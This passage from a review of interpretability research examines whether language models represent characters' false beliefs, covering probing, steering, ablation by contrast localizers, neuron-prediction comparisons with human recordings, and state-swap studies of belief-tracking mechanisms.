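Mistral got better at distinguishing characters who saw the change from those who didn't. DeepSeek mostly became more likely to answer that the character was wrong. Its score on false beliefs rose by 27 points, but it got hardly any more pairs fully right, and a random push increased that number slightly more. A higher false-belief score can therefore reflect a changed bias instead of better reasoning.

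Zhu and colleagues also applied the direction derived from questions about beliefs to questions about what the character would do next, and Mistral's score on false-belief stories rose from 30% to 40%. This matters because part of the concept of belief is that beliefs guide action. The effect is modest, and the model still got most of these questions wrong.

Bortoletto and colleagues steered models without training a probe. They computed the average difference between a model's hidden states for correct and incorrect statements of what a character believes, then added this difference to the hidden states while the model answered. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, accuracy rose from 84% to 97% on true beliefs and from 56% to 94% on false ones. The share of stories for which the model answered both versions correctly rose from 47% to 91%, but in the smaller chat model this share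 rose only from 55% to 57%.

A new bias alone can't explain the larger model's improvement, because the model did better on both versions. The researchers added the same numbers whether or not the character had seen the change, so the numbers couldn't have supplied that information. The model must already have had it and failed to use it.

It is less clear what the added numbers represent. Bortoletto and colleagues interpret them as a direction for taking another agent's perspective. But the numbers come from comparing correct answers with incorrect ones, so they might push the model towards any answer that fits the text. Researchers could check this by adding the same numbers while the model answers factual questions about the stories. If those answers improved just as much, the effect would have little to do with perspectives.

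### Information that is present but unused

In neuroscience, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein have criticised what they call the decoder's dictum, the assumption that if researchers can decode something from brain activity, the brain represents it. A classifier might rely on a pattern that no other part of the brain uses.

Recordings from unconscious patients show that information about speech can be decoded from neurons even when the person doesn't understand what is being said. Katlowitz (2025) describes recordings from the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, in patients under general anaesthesia. While recorded speech played, neurons there carried information about the meaning and grammar of the words, and even about the meaning of words still to come, although the patients couldn't have answered a question about what they were hearing.

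Language models can also carry information at tokens where they don't use it. Steele and colleagues cite research by Li and colleagues in which a probe could read, throughout a text, which task the model should perform, but this information affected the model only at certain tokens. A probe applied at the wrong token might therefore find a belief that does not affect the answer.

Bortoletto and colleagues followed Hewitt and Liang in retraining their probes on random labels as a control task, and accuracy fell to chance. But accuracy would also fall to chance for a probe that relied on superficial clues.

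Testing a specific alternative is more informative. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tested one for "beliefs" in a statistical sense, meaning a running estimate of the hidden state of a random process. The researchers compared their probes' accuracy with the accuracy expected if the model tracked only next-token probabilities. Across 40 processes, the probes' advantage over this alternative was large where the theory predicted a large one. The probes had no advantage for a process where the two explanations were equivalent.

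A similar check would be useful for Tom and the jar. If a probe decodes "table" just before the model answers, it may be detecting Tom's belief or only the next word. Decoding words from the patients' neurons is ambiguous in the same way. To distinguish the belief from the next word, a researcher could ask a question whose answer depends on Tom's belief but doesn't mention the table, such as whether he will open the cupboard.

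Steering a model along a direction comes closer to showing that the model uses the information, because it changes the answers. But steering may put the model into a state that no story would produce, and the model's ordinary answers might not depend on that direction.

### Predicting a neuron from a model

Researchers can compare brains and models without deciding which dimension corresponds to which cell. They present the same sentences to a person and a model, and for each neuron they look for weights that turn the model's hidden state into a prediction of how much the neuron will fire:

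predicted firing = *b* + *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ

Here *h*₁ to *h*ₙ are the numbers in the hidden state. The researchers then test the weights on new sentences and measure how closely the predictions match the neuron's firing. Rotating the hidden state does not affect this match, because different weights can compensate for the rotation.

This method is common in brain imaging. *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories* (2024) applied it to three people who each listened to 20 hours of speech in a scanner. For many voxels (the small blocks of tissue a scan distinguishes), the correlation between predicted and actual activity was above 0.7.

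Single-neuron recordings of language are rarer, and most recent ones concern the meaning of words. *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution* describes cells in the left middle frontal gyrus of awake surgical patients. The corrected sites of the 2021 recordings reach the edge of the same gyrus. According to Harvard Medical School, the researchers could use the cells' activity while people listened to predict the meaning of the words they heard.

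In *Attention is all you need (in the brain)*, researchers recorded single neurons in the hippocampus while people listened to podcasts. The neural response to a word matched a weighted sum of the vectors representing that word and its context words. The weight of each context word was related to how much attention a language model gave it.

In *A vectorial code for semantics in human hippocampus*, Franch, Mickiewicz and colleagues (2025) recorded hundreds of hippocampal neurons during stories. According to the abstract, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, single cells responded to several unrelated categories of words, but the cells as a group responded more similarly to words with more similar meanings. Someone looking for a single cell that stands for one meaning would have missed this pattern.

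A later study by the same researchers as the 2023 preprint made this kind of comparison for speech production. PsyPost's *Neuroscience breakthrough uses AI to uncover the cellular building blocks* reports that information from language models predicted the firing of single neurons, most strongly about a second before the person said the word. The cells' activity reflected up to five preceding words. When the researchers gave the models swapped sentences or meaningless words, the predictions failed. So the method works with single human neurons, at least for language.

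The work closest to theory of mind uses brain imaging. In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) used a small language model to predict voxel activity in eight people listening to 200 varied sentences. They used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to convert the model's 2,304 hidden-state dimensions into about 32,000 features, most of them inactive in any one sentence. This is an attempt to undo superposition, and many of the features are easier to interpret than the dimensions. Around 18 features per voxel predicted the activity about as well as the full hidden state.

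One group of voxels responded to features associated with people, including emotions, relationships, pronouns and descriptions of what someone was doing. The researchers searched the whole left hemisphere for other voxels with the same response pattern. In the five participants with more than a few such voxels, 143 of 178 were in the part of the left temporo-parietal junction usually associated with theory of mind. Of the 86 voxels that these features predicted well but that lacked the pattern, only 20 were in that region.

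The location is striking because nothing in the search favoured it, and imaging and brain injury studies also link this region to theory of mind. But the sentences weren't about false beliefs, and "his" or "she resigned" mentions a person without requiring the listener to work out what anyone thinks. The researchers also didn't use a theory-of-mind localizer to find the region in each participant, so they don't claim that the voxels belong to it.

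Lepori and colleagues also found that the surprise of the words in a sentence can account for some matches between models and brains. In the language area of the middle frontal gyrus, the model's features did not significantly improve predictions beyond those based on average word surprise. Studies that use a language model to predict the activity of the neurons reported in 2021 should therefore include surprise as a rival explanation.

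Even without such a rival, an accurate prediction of brain activity is hard to interpret. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) points out that a hidden state contains information about vocabulary, grammar, meaning and context, and any mixture of these could make the prediction accurate. Similarly, *Reassessing prediction in the brain* (2024) cautions that being able to predict the brain activity that precedes a word doesn't show that the brain has already activated that word.

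As of October 2026, no study seems to have used a language model's hidden states to predict how single neurons fire during false-belief stories. The hospital group could try this, because it has neural recordings from such stories and has given closely matched stories to models.

However, predicting a neuron's firing across all the stories wouldn't be enough. If the neuron fires more for false beliefs, any model hidden state that distinguishes false from true beliefs will predict some of the neuron's firing. A better test, using only false-belief stories, would be whether the model predicts which of them make it fire most.

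That would be difficult with the existing data, because the cells fired rarely and each patient heard few stories. Lepori and colleagues had only 200 sentences, but they played each one three times and kept only voxels that responded consistently. A fair attempt with neurons would probably need much longer recordings, such as those possible in patients with epilepsy.

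## Switching off units chosen by false-belief contrasts

Ablation is a more direct way than steering to test whether a model relies on particular units. Researchers switch some units off, usually by setting their activations to zero, and see what the model can no longer do.

If a model uses its selective units to reason about beliefs, switching them off should make it worse at questions like the one about Tom. Its performance on these questions should fall more than when researchers switch off the same number of other units, because losing any units might do some harm. It should also fall more than its performance on other tasks, such as arithmetic. Otherwise the units might do something that every task requires, like keeping track of word order.

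### A precedent from language

To find a person's language areas, neuroscientists compare brain activity for sentences with activity for strings of made-up words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied this method to language models in *The LLM Language Network*. They ran each model on 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, all twelve words long, and recorded every hidden-state dimension after every layer. Each dimension at each layer is one unit, so a model with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions per layer has 131,072 units. For each unit, they calculated a t-value, the difference between its average values for the two sets divided by the uncertainty in that difference. They defined the model's language network as the 1% of units with the highest t-values, about 1,300 in a model of this size.

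Switching off the language units severely impaired all ten models tested. Given "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B normally continues "jumps over the lazy dog", and it still did so after losing a random 1% of its units. Without its language units, it wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". Switching off only 0.125% of a model's units lowered scores on three sets of language tests when those were language units, but made little difference when they were chosen at random.

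Random units aren't a perfect control, because a few hidden-state dimensions have far larger values than the rest, and setting one of these to zero changes the hidden state much more. If the localizer tends to select these dimensions and random draws mostly don't, some of the extra harm could be due to their large values. Still, the effect on language was so large and consistent that the method looked promising for other abilities.

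AlKhamissi and colleagues used a theory-of-mind localizer from brain imaging to select units in ten language models. Switching off these units impaired performance more than switching off random ones in only four of the models. Their main figure averages those four models separately from the other six, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in a typical model.

### Ten stories about beliefs and ten about photographs

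Some of the same researchers then examined theory of mind more thoroughly. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) studied 11 language models and five vision-language models, which process images as well as text. The models had between 3 and 90 billion parameters. The researchers ran the belief tests only on the language models.

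The localizer consisted of ten false-belief and ten false-photograph stories from brain-imaging research. The researchers averaged each unit's value over all the tokens in a story, ranked the units by t-value and set the values of the top 1% to zero. For comparison, they did the same with the 1% with the lowest t-values and with 15 random selections of 1%.

They then tested the models on three collections of questions about what a character believes:

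| Collection | Questions | Material |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 231 | Short computer-generated stories in which someone moves an object |
| OpenToM | 686 | Longer stories whose characters have personalities and intentions |
| FANToM | 642 | Conversations that people leave and rejoin, missing what others say |

Switching off the top units did not hurt performance significantly more than the two alternatives did. The localizer had found units that responded differently to beliefs and photographs, but the models didn't seem to depend especially on those units to answer questions about beliefs.

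The researchers also built an arithmetic localizer from 100 hard problems, with numbers between 100 and 200, and 100 easy ones, with numbers up to 20. On all three belief tests, the models lost more accuracy with the arithmetic units switched off than with the belief units switched off. If each localizer had found the units for its own task, one would expect switching off the belief units to cause the larger loss.

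The arithmetic units may have little to do with arithmetic, however. On a large set of mathematics problems, switching them off did significantly less harm than switching off the units ranked lowest for arithmetic. The localizer's problems were written out in words, and "one hundred and forty-six" is longer than "seven", so it may have selected units that respond to text length. Losing such units could plausibly harm performance on almost any task.

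The comparison with the lowest-ranked units is less informative than it seems. Jamaa and colleagues describe these units as the least active, but a unit with a strongly negative t-value has reliably higher values for photograph stories than for belief stories, so it distinguishes the two as well as a top unit does.

It also doesn't matter which kind of story gives a unit its higher value. Reversing the sign of one dimension throughout a model, like rotating the hidden states, needn't change the model's answers. A unit with values of 3 for beliefs and 1 for photographs would then have −3 and −1, and would move from the top of the ranking to the bottom. If the model uses selective dimensions to reason about beliefs, there is no reason to expect the bottom 1% to contribute less than the top 1%. So only the comparison with random units counts against the localizer.

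### A larger set of stories

Tsvilodub and colleagues used a much larger collection of stories and got a slightly more positive result. They used GPT-5 to write 1,400 new items modelled on stories used in brain imaging. The items formed four sets, about beliefs and desires, what speakers mean, economic games, and moral intentions.

In one of the games, Nora has 20 euros to share with Ben and intends to offer him half. A glitch changes her offer to one euro, and Ben rejects it. The question is what Ben believes about Nora in one version of the item, and how much money he now has in the other. Both versions use the same story, so a difference in results can't come from the story's wording, though it could come from the question's.

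The researchers tested 20 models on theory of mind and pragmatics (working out what someone means beyond their literal words, as with irony). They switched off at most 1% of each model's units. As controls, they used the same number of units with t-values close to zero, which avoids the problem with Jamaa and colleagues' lowest-ranked units.

Switching off the selected units lowered theory-of-mind scores slightly more than switching off the control units did. The total drop was 0.25 in log-odds, which was 0.06 more than the drop with the controls. A model that began with 70% correct would fall to about 64.5% with the selected units off and about 66% with the control units off. Most of the drop therefore came from switching off that many units, whether or not they were selective. The results for pragmatics were similar, with a total drop of 0.30 and an extra drop of 0.07 compared with the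 controls.

It's also unclear whether the selected units were specific to reasoning about minds. Scores on tests of grammar and basic inference didn't clearly fall, but the drop in pragmatics wasn't clearly larger than the changes in those scores. Switching off the selected units also harmed entity tracking, the ability to keep track of which objects are where, about as much as it harmed theory of mind. You can't say where Tom thinks the jar is without keeping track of the jar, so worse entity tracking could explain some of the drop in theory of mind. A good localizer should have excluded units for entity tracking, since photograph stories also require readers to keep track of objects.

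These findings don't necessarily conflict with those of Jamaa and colleagues, because the two studies differ in several ways:

| | Jamaa and colleagues | Tsvilodub and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Items of each kind in the localizer | 10 | 100 |
| Value used for each unit | Average over the story's tokens | Value at the last token before the answer |
| Control units | Random, or lowest t-values | t-values closest to zero |
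| Model's answer | The letter it generates | The option it finds more probable |
| Tests | Three belief tests, 11 models | 19 to 24 tests of theory of mind and pragmatics per model, 20 models |

An extra loss of one or two percentage points would be easy to miss with 11 models and three tests. Neither study found a loss close to the collapse that AlKhamissi and colleagues saw when they switched off language units.

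### Sensitive weights

In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) report a finding that seems at first to contradict the null result. They studied weights, which stay the same whatever text a model is processing, and estimated how much a small change to each one would affect the model's errors on theory-of-mind stories. They took the most sensitive weights, left out those that also mattered most for ordinary web text, and replaced each of the rest with an average value. This changed at most 0.005% of the model's weights.

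The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 fell from 62% to 49% in its average score on eight kinds of story. Its score fell from 66% to 32% on stories where a character has a false belief about what is in a container, and from 48% to 20% on stories about a moved object. Disturbing random weights had no such effect.

The models also became worse at repeating a passage word for word, and most did worse on an exam covering 57 subjects, so the damage wasn't specific to beliefs. A model that has trouble repeating a sentence will probably also have trouble following what a character saw. Many of the sensitive weights are in the part of the model that determines which earlier tokens an attention head draws on, and their effect depends on how the model encodes word order. Attention heads often put spare attention on the first token of a text, but after the disturbance, some of it went to other tokens,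 including commas.

In one story, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". If Sam reads the label without looking inside, she thinks the bag contains chocolate. If she looks inside, she knows it contains popcorn. After the disturbance, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3's score rose from 87.5% to 96% on stories where Sam only reads the label, but fell from 41% to 17% on stories where she looks inside. The model seems to have gone by the label more often, whether or not Sam had looked inside. Its average score fell even though it could still answer false-belief questions.

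The reported effect is probably also too large, because Wu and colleagues tried about 25 different numbers of weights for each model and reported the one that lowered theory-of-mind scores most. They found no harmful set of weights in Jamba, which doesn't use the same method of encoding word order. Its average score rose slightly, from 61.8% to 63.4%.

The experiments support the claim that models need to track word positions to answer questions about beliefs, as they do for many other questions. Denghui Zhang, one of the researchers, goes further in a press release from Stevens Institute of Technology, saying the results suggest that models use patterns for tracking word positions to form internal "beliefs". The experiments don't conflict with the null result, because Wu and colleagues selected weights for their effect on errors, whereas Jamaa and colleagues selected units for how differently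 they responded to two kinds of story.

### What a null result can mean

Ten stories of each kind may be too few to find the right units. Ranking units always produces a top 1%, even if none of them distinguishes beliefs from photographs. Suppose one unit in 200 does distinguish them, its values for the two kinds of story differing on average by half a standard deviation, and the rest vary at random. With ten stories of each kind, a genuine unit has only about a 10% chance of reaching the top 1%, and about one in 20 of the units switched off would be genuine. With 100 stories of each kind, a genuine unit's chance rises to over 80%, and about two in five of the units switched off would be genuine.

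Using more stories doesn't solve the problem by itself, though. Tsvilodub and colleagues checked whether units selected with 90% of their items also distinguished the two kinds of story in the remaining 10%. The units for speakers' meanings and moral intentions usually did, but switching them off didn't clearly do more harm than switching off control units. Only the units for beliefs and desires and those for economic games had a clear extra effect when switched off. Units can therefore reliably distinguish two kinds of story without being especially important for answering questions about either.

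The tests may also have missed some of the harm from switching off the units. Jamaa and colleagues describe their questions as already a substantial challenge for the models, and if a model is close to guessing, its accuracy can't fall much further. They scored only false-belief questions on ToMi and OpenToM, so a model that became more inclined to say that characters were wrong could have scored higher without reasoning any better. Zhu and colleagues saw this change in bias when they steered DeepSeek, and including true-belief stories would have helped Jamaa and colleagues to detect it.

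Setting a hidden-state dimension to zero can also cause problems because zero may be far from its normal values. Zeroing a dimension that is usually close to 8 puts the model in an unusual state and might disrupt all sorts of tasks, while zeroing one that is usually close to zero does almost nothing. T-values depend on how much a dimension differs between two kinds of story, not on its average value, so the harm from zeroing may have little to do with selectivity. Replacing the dimension's value with its average, or with its value from another run as state swaps do, would disturb the model less.

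Another possibility is redundancy. If two groups of units both encode what Tom thinks, a model could answer correctly with either one, so switching off one group wouldn't lower its accuracy even though the model normally uses both. For the same reason, G.T.'s success on belief tests after her stroke doesn't show that the cortex she lost had never contributed to theory of mind.

Single dimensions may also be the wrong units to switch off, because a model can represent a feature as a direction across many of them. If Tom's belief is spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, switching off 41 of them weakens the signal by only about 1%. Even if the signal lost a different 41 dimensions in each of ten layers, about 90% of it would remain. So if switching off single dimensions has no effect, the model may still use a direction that a linear probe could find.

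### Selectivity and influence

Researchers can also choose units by their estimated influence on the answer. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, did this with neurons inside layers. They gave models pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and estimated each neuron's influence as

influence = (value in the first problem − value in the second) × effect of a small change in the neuron on the answer.

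A localizer measures only the first factor, the difference in a neuron's value between the two problems. Suppose one neuron has values of 4 and 1, but changing it has no effect on the answer. Its estimated influence is 3 × 0 = 0. Another neuron has values of 1.5 and 1, and each increase of 1 in its value raises the score for the right answer by 2. Its estimated influence is 0.5 × 2 = 1, although a localizer might rank it much lower than the first neuron.

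Han and colleagues studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, using 46 tasks in language and formal, physical and social reasoning. For each task, they found the most influential 0.1% of neurons, replaced those neurons' values with the ones from the alternative problem, and measured the effect on every other task.

| Neurons important for a task in | Average loss on other tasks in the same area | Average loss on tasks in other areas |
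|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Switching off the neurons selected for social reasoning reduced performance more on other social tasks than on non-social tasks, which is the pattern Jamaa and colleagues had looked for with beliefs. The losses aren't just a result of selecting influential neurons, because the researchers measured them on tasks they hadn't used for selection. Setting the neurons' outputs to zero gave similar results. This suggests that zeroing can work for neurons inside layers, though it's a less drastic change for them than for hidden-state dimensions because their outputs are often near zero.

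The effect was smaller for social reasoning than for the other areas. Most of the nine social tasks were about emotions, relationships, goals or social norms, and only one was about inferring what someone believes. The study is good evidence that models have neurons that matter more for social reasoning than for other tasks, but it doesn't show that any of them are specialised for beliefs, let alone false beliefs.

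Selectivity is still useful for finding units worth testing, but it can't replace ablation. It worked well for language, and Tsvilodub and colleagues' results suggest that units selected with belief stories matter slightly more than unselective ones. In 2023, Jamali and colleagues reported hidden-state dimensions that distinguished false from true beliefs, but the ablation studies chose their units in other ways, so we still don't know whether models use those dimensions to answer questions about beliefs.

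## Swapping internal states to find where belief and reality separate

In a state swap, researchers run a model on two texts, copy part of its internal state from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes as expected from the copied information. This can show both that the model depends on that part of its state and what information the part carries, while switching off a unit can show only that the model depends on it.

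### How a state swap works

Suppose a model reads "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", and then has to continue "Anna thinks the cup is". It should answer "blue". To find out where the model holds Anna's colour, a researcher could do the following:

1. Run the model on this text (the original) and check that it answers "blue".
2. Run it on a second text (the donor) in which Anna believes the cup is green, and save the hidden states.
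3. Run the original again, but at one token and one layer, replace the hidden state with the one from the donor.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and read the answer.

If the answer changes to "green", the copied hidden state carried the colour and later layers used it. If it stays "blue", the colour was stored somewhere else, or the model had already passed it to another token.

Copying a whole hidden state also copies everything else in it. Researchers can be more precise by swapping only along a few directions, which together define a low-dimensional subspace. Suppose that hidden states have just two numbers, the original's is (7, 1), the donor's is (5, −10), and the colour lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The original's reading along this direction is 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 5, and the donor's is 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 × 10 = −5. To change the original's reading from 5 to −5, the researcher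 adds −10 times the direction, or (−6, −8), which gives (1, −7). The reading along the perpendicular direction, (0.8, −0.6), is 5 both before and after the swap, so whatever the model stores there is unaffected.

Because nobody knows the right directions in advance, Steele and colleagues found them with a method called Distributed Alignment Search. It starts with a few arbitrary directions, swaps internal states along them for many pairs of texts, and repeatedly adjusts the directions, but not the model's weights, to make the donor's answer more probable. The researchers then tested the resulting directions on pairs they hadn't used in the search. They also compared these directions with random ones, since almost any swap changes some answers.

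The tests used 72 to 96 unseen items per model, depending on the experiment. These were new combinations of a few names, objects and colours in the same sentence templates, so success shows that the directions don't depend on particular items, but not that they would work in ordinary prose.

### How a model looks back at the story

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used state swaps to trace a model's steps from a story to its answer. In one story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes is in one of the containers.

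The researchers built a new dataset of such stories, CausalToM, because changing one detail of an existing story often made the rest incoherent. They studied Llama-3-70B in most detail and repeated the experiments on Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. All three models answered at least 88% of the questions correctly, whether or not the stories stated who could see whom. Each swap experiment used 80 pairs of stories.

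The mechanism they found works rather like a cloakroom. An attendant tears a numbered ticket in two, pins one half to your coat and gives you the other. When you come back, the attendant matches the halves and fetches the coat. The model's version, which the researchers call a lookback, has four steps:

1. The model numbers the characters, objects and drinks by order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are each second.
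2. Attention heads copy the character's and object's numbers to the token for the drink. The token "coffee" now carries "second character, second object", as well as its own number, "second drink".
3. When the question asks about Carla and the cup, their numbers reach the last token before the answer. An attention head matches them with the numbers at "coffee" and fetches "second drink".
4. In later layers, another lookback uses "second drink" to find the same token again and fetch the word "coffee".

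The best evidence for the last two steps comes from swapping hidden states between two stories. The original story mentioned beer and then coffee, and its answer was "coffee". The donor story had different drinks, and its answer was "tea", the first one mentioned. The researchers copied the hidden state of the last token from the donor into the original. After layer 56, the swap changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the hidden state contained the word itself. Between layers 34 and 52, it changed the answer to "beer", which was neither story's answer and didn't appear in the donor. This would make sense if the swap copied "first drink", because beer was the first drink in the original. Merely damaging the model wouldn't be expected to produce "beer" so consistently.

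The researchers also swapped the numbers of the characters and objects at their tokens in the story. This generally didn't change the answer, because the information at the drinks' tokens and the information at the question changed together and still matched. When the researchers held the drinks' tokens fixed, so that only the information at the question changed, the model answered with the other drink.

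### When one character sees another

Bob doesn't know what is in Carla's cup unless he saw her fill it. In some stories, the researchers added that Bob could observe Carla's actions but she couldn't observe his. This changed the correct answer about what Bob believes is in the cup from "unknown" to "coffee".

To find out how the model uses this information, the researchers copied hidden states from a story in which the character could see into one in which he couldn't. Copying the states of the sentence about who sees whom changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink, but only in layers 10 to 23. Copying the states of the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. In the layers between, the answer changed only when both sets of states were copied together. This again suggests that the model uses two pieces of information that have to match, one at the sentence about seeing and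 the other at the question.

It's less clear what the model fetches when they do match. Prakash and colleagues suggest it fetches the number of the character who was watched, which would let it look up what that character did. They couldn't confirm this with only two characters.

The visibility lookback is the part of the mechanism most closely related to theory of mind. The rest would be just as useful for answering "What did Carla put in the cup?", which is not about beliefs. The prompt also helped the models by stating the rules, including that characters form beliefs only by acting or by watching someone act.

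Nobody in the main stories has a false belief. Bob either knows what is in the cup or has no idea, so these experiments are about knowledge and ignorance. Tom, by contrast, has a definite but outdated belief about the jar.

The researchers also tested Llama-3-70B on some false-belief stories from an existing dataset, BigToM. Copying the hidden states that carry whether the character saw a change switched the model's answer from the one for a true belief to the one for a false belief, and vice versa. The effects appeared in similar layers to those for CausalToM, but different directions carried the information. This evidence, which the researchers call preliminary, suggests that the model uses similar steps for both kinds of story, but not a single set of directions for all beliefs. In stories with three characters, none of the three models reliably tracked who had seen whom.

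### One slot for Anna's blue and reality's red

Steele and colleagues studied texts in which a belief conflicts with reality, like the one about Anna's cup. They used versions of Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 with 7 or 14 billion parameters. The same text could end with "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is".

They first looked at the colour words. They trained a subspace there to control the model's answer about Anna's belief, then used it without retraining to change the answer about reality. They measured transfer as

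transfer = (effect on the other question − effect of random directions) / (effect on its own question − effect of random directions).

A score of 100% means that the subspace works as well on the other question as on its own. The main scores ranged from 89% to 95%. In OLMo-2, transfer was 89% from belief to reality and 85% from reality to belief. A version with materials instead of colours gave 94%.

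The researchers call this subspace a value slot. It holds "blue" in the same form whether Anna believes the cup is blue or it really is blue, so the slot isn't where the model separates belief from reality. The shared form isn't very surprising, because the researchers searched for directions that change the colour, and "blue" is the same word in both sentences.

The colour words carry more information than the slot does. In one model, a linear probe perfectly distinguished colour words in the sentence about Anna's belief from those in the sentence about reality, but the swaps show that the directions controlling the colour don't make that distinction. A study that relied on decoding, as the 2023 preprint did, could have led researchers to conclude that the model distinguishes belief from reality at these words.

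### A switch at the question

The models separate belief from reality at the end of the question. When the prompt ended with just "The cup is", they usually gave the real colour, red. The researchers then took the models' internal state from a text about someone's belief and copied its values along a few directions into the state at the last token. That text was about a different object in a different colour, such as a green bowl.

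The model would have answered "green" if the swap had carried the donor's colour, and "blue", the colour Anna believes the cup to be, if it had carried something like "answer according to the belief". It gave the believed colour in every case. Copying from a text about reality instead changed an answer based on belief to the cup's real colour.

Steele and colleagues call these directions routers because they select which of the two colours the model outputs. The belief router and the reality router are almost at right angles. When the researchers used one in place of the other, it had at most 28% of the effect, and almost none in Mistral and OLMo-2. In one model, a router trained on "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced", so it wasn't specific to one verb.

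Beliefs about beliefs seem to have the same structure as simple beliefs. When asked a question like what Anna thinks Ben thinks, one model reused the slot for simple beliefs, and another had a separate router for the nested belief. The researchers consider this preliminary because they tested each part in only one model.

### Stated beliefs and inferred ones

"Anna believes the cup is blue" states the belief outright, but in the story about Tom, you have to infer his belief from what he saw. Steele and colleagues compared stated beliefs with inferred ones. In one inferred case, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna paint it. Carol should think the cup is blue, which is false if Ben painted last.

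A subspace trained on stated beliefs also changed the answers for inferred beliefs, and vice versa. Transfer was between 74% and 97% in base models, which haven't had further training on instructions. The two subspaces had eight dimensions each and shared about three. After instruction training, transfer in Qwen-7B was 89% from inferred to stated beliefs but only 47% from stated to inferred.

The two kinds of belief therefore seem to end up in the same slot, but they get there differently. For inferred beliefs, when the researchers changed the text so that Carol saw Ben instead of Anna, the answer switched to Ben's colour in about 99% of cases. For stated beliefs, adding a sentence about what someone saw almost never changed the answer. Steele and colleagues think that an inferred belief reaches the slot through a visibility lookback like the one Prakash and colleagues found. But they didn't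 trace the lookback inside their own models, because this experiment changed only the text.

In a behavioural test of GPT-4o-mini, a character was said to believe an object was one colour, and someone then painted it another. The model gave the new colour 91% of the time if the character saw this happen, and kept the old colour 84% of the time if the character didn't.

In the 2023 preprint, a word like "unaware" could reveal the type of story. These results avoid that problem because "Carol sees Anna but not Ben" and "Carol sees Ben but not Anna" contain the same words. However, a model could still use a shortcut, finding the name after "sees" and returning the colour that person used, without any general understanding of how seeing leads to belief.

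The answers were also always colours, or materials in one control. The researchers never asked what Carol would do because of her belief, such as which paint she would buy to touch up the cup, so the experiments don't test the link between belief and action.

### Whether a swap reveals the model's own mechanism

A search for directions that change the answer may find some that the model doesn't normally use. Steele and colleagues discuss a version of this objection by Denis Sutter and colleagues (2025), who argue that researchers can match any network to any algorithm if the mapping between them can be arbitrarily complicated. The swaps would then succeed whatever the model was doing.

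Restricting the search to straight directions reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose one number in the hidden state is 1 for blue and −1 for red, but no later layer uses it. A second number would push the answer towards "blue" if it were positive, but it is always zero on ordinary text. The hidden state is therefore (1, 0) for blue and (−1, 0) for red, and the model gets its answer from somewhere else. Swapping either number alone doesn't change the answer. Swapping along the diagonal, which mixes the two equally, turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1). The answer then changes to "blue" because the swap has activated the second number, which the model doesn't normally use.

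Steele and colleagues give several reasons to think that this isn't what happened. They used only straight directions and subtracted the effect of random ones. They also found patterns they wouldn't expect from directions that merely fit the training pairs. For example, the directions for belief also changed answers about reality, although nobody had trained them to.

Their most direct test was to remove a router's directions during an ordinary run, without copying anything in. In OLMo-2, removing the belief router cut accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero, and removing the reality router cut accuracy on reality questions from 100% to 2%. Removing random directions or the other router had little effect. Results were similar in Qwen-7B, though its accuracy was lower to begin with.

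This is good evidence that the effect is specific to each router, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. In the example with two numbers, removing the diagonal direction turns (−1, 0) into (−0.5, 0.5), which also pushes the answer towards "blue". The transfer between questions doesn't settle it either, because an unused number that pushes answers towards "blue" could do so for any question. A stricter test would split each direction into a part that affects later layers and a part that doesn't, then swap only the first part, which wouldn't change the answer in the example.

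Swapping whole hidden states also avoids this problem, because it would turn (−1, 0) into (1, 0) and leave the answer unchanged. Prakash and colleagues swapped both whole hidden states and subspaces, so the objection is weaker against their results.

Another result suggests that the swapped states in the belief study weren't entirely natural. Copying the belief router into a question that already asked about a belief should have changed nothing, but in Qwen it partly disrupted the answer. Steele and colleagues attribute this to the donor texts and list it as a limitation of the technique.

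### Paintings, hypotheticals and yesterday

Paintings, dreams and memories can differ from reality, just as beliefs can. A blue cup may be green in any of them. Philosophers and linguists often treat these cases separately because they follow different logical rules. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier instead proposed that people understand all of them by setting up a "mental space", a partial picture in which the same object can have different properties.

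Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, tested whether language models treat hypotheticals, beliefs and statements about the past alike. They trained eight directions to control a model's answer in one kind of context, such as "if things were different, the cup would be green", and then used the same directions in other kinds. On their transfer measure, 0% means the directions worked no better than random ones, and 100% means they worked as well as in the original context. They decided in advance to count an average of 70% or more as evidence of a shared mechanism.

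| Model | Average transfer between contexts | Range over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 73% | 67–78% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 89% | 88–89% |
| Falcon3-3B | 71% | 66–74% |

Beliefs didn't stand out from other kinds of context, since directions transferred between beliefs and hypotheticals only slightly better than the average between different kinds. Directions trained on the past also worked for the future, a context the researchers added later. Directions trained on paintings transferred less well to other contexts.

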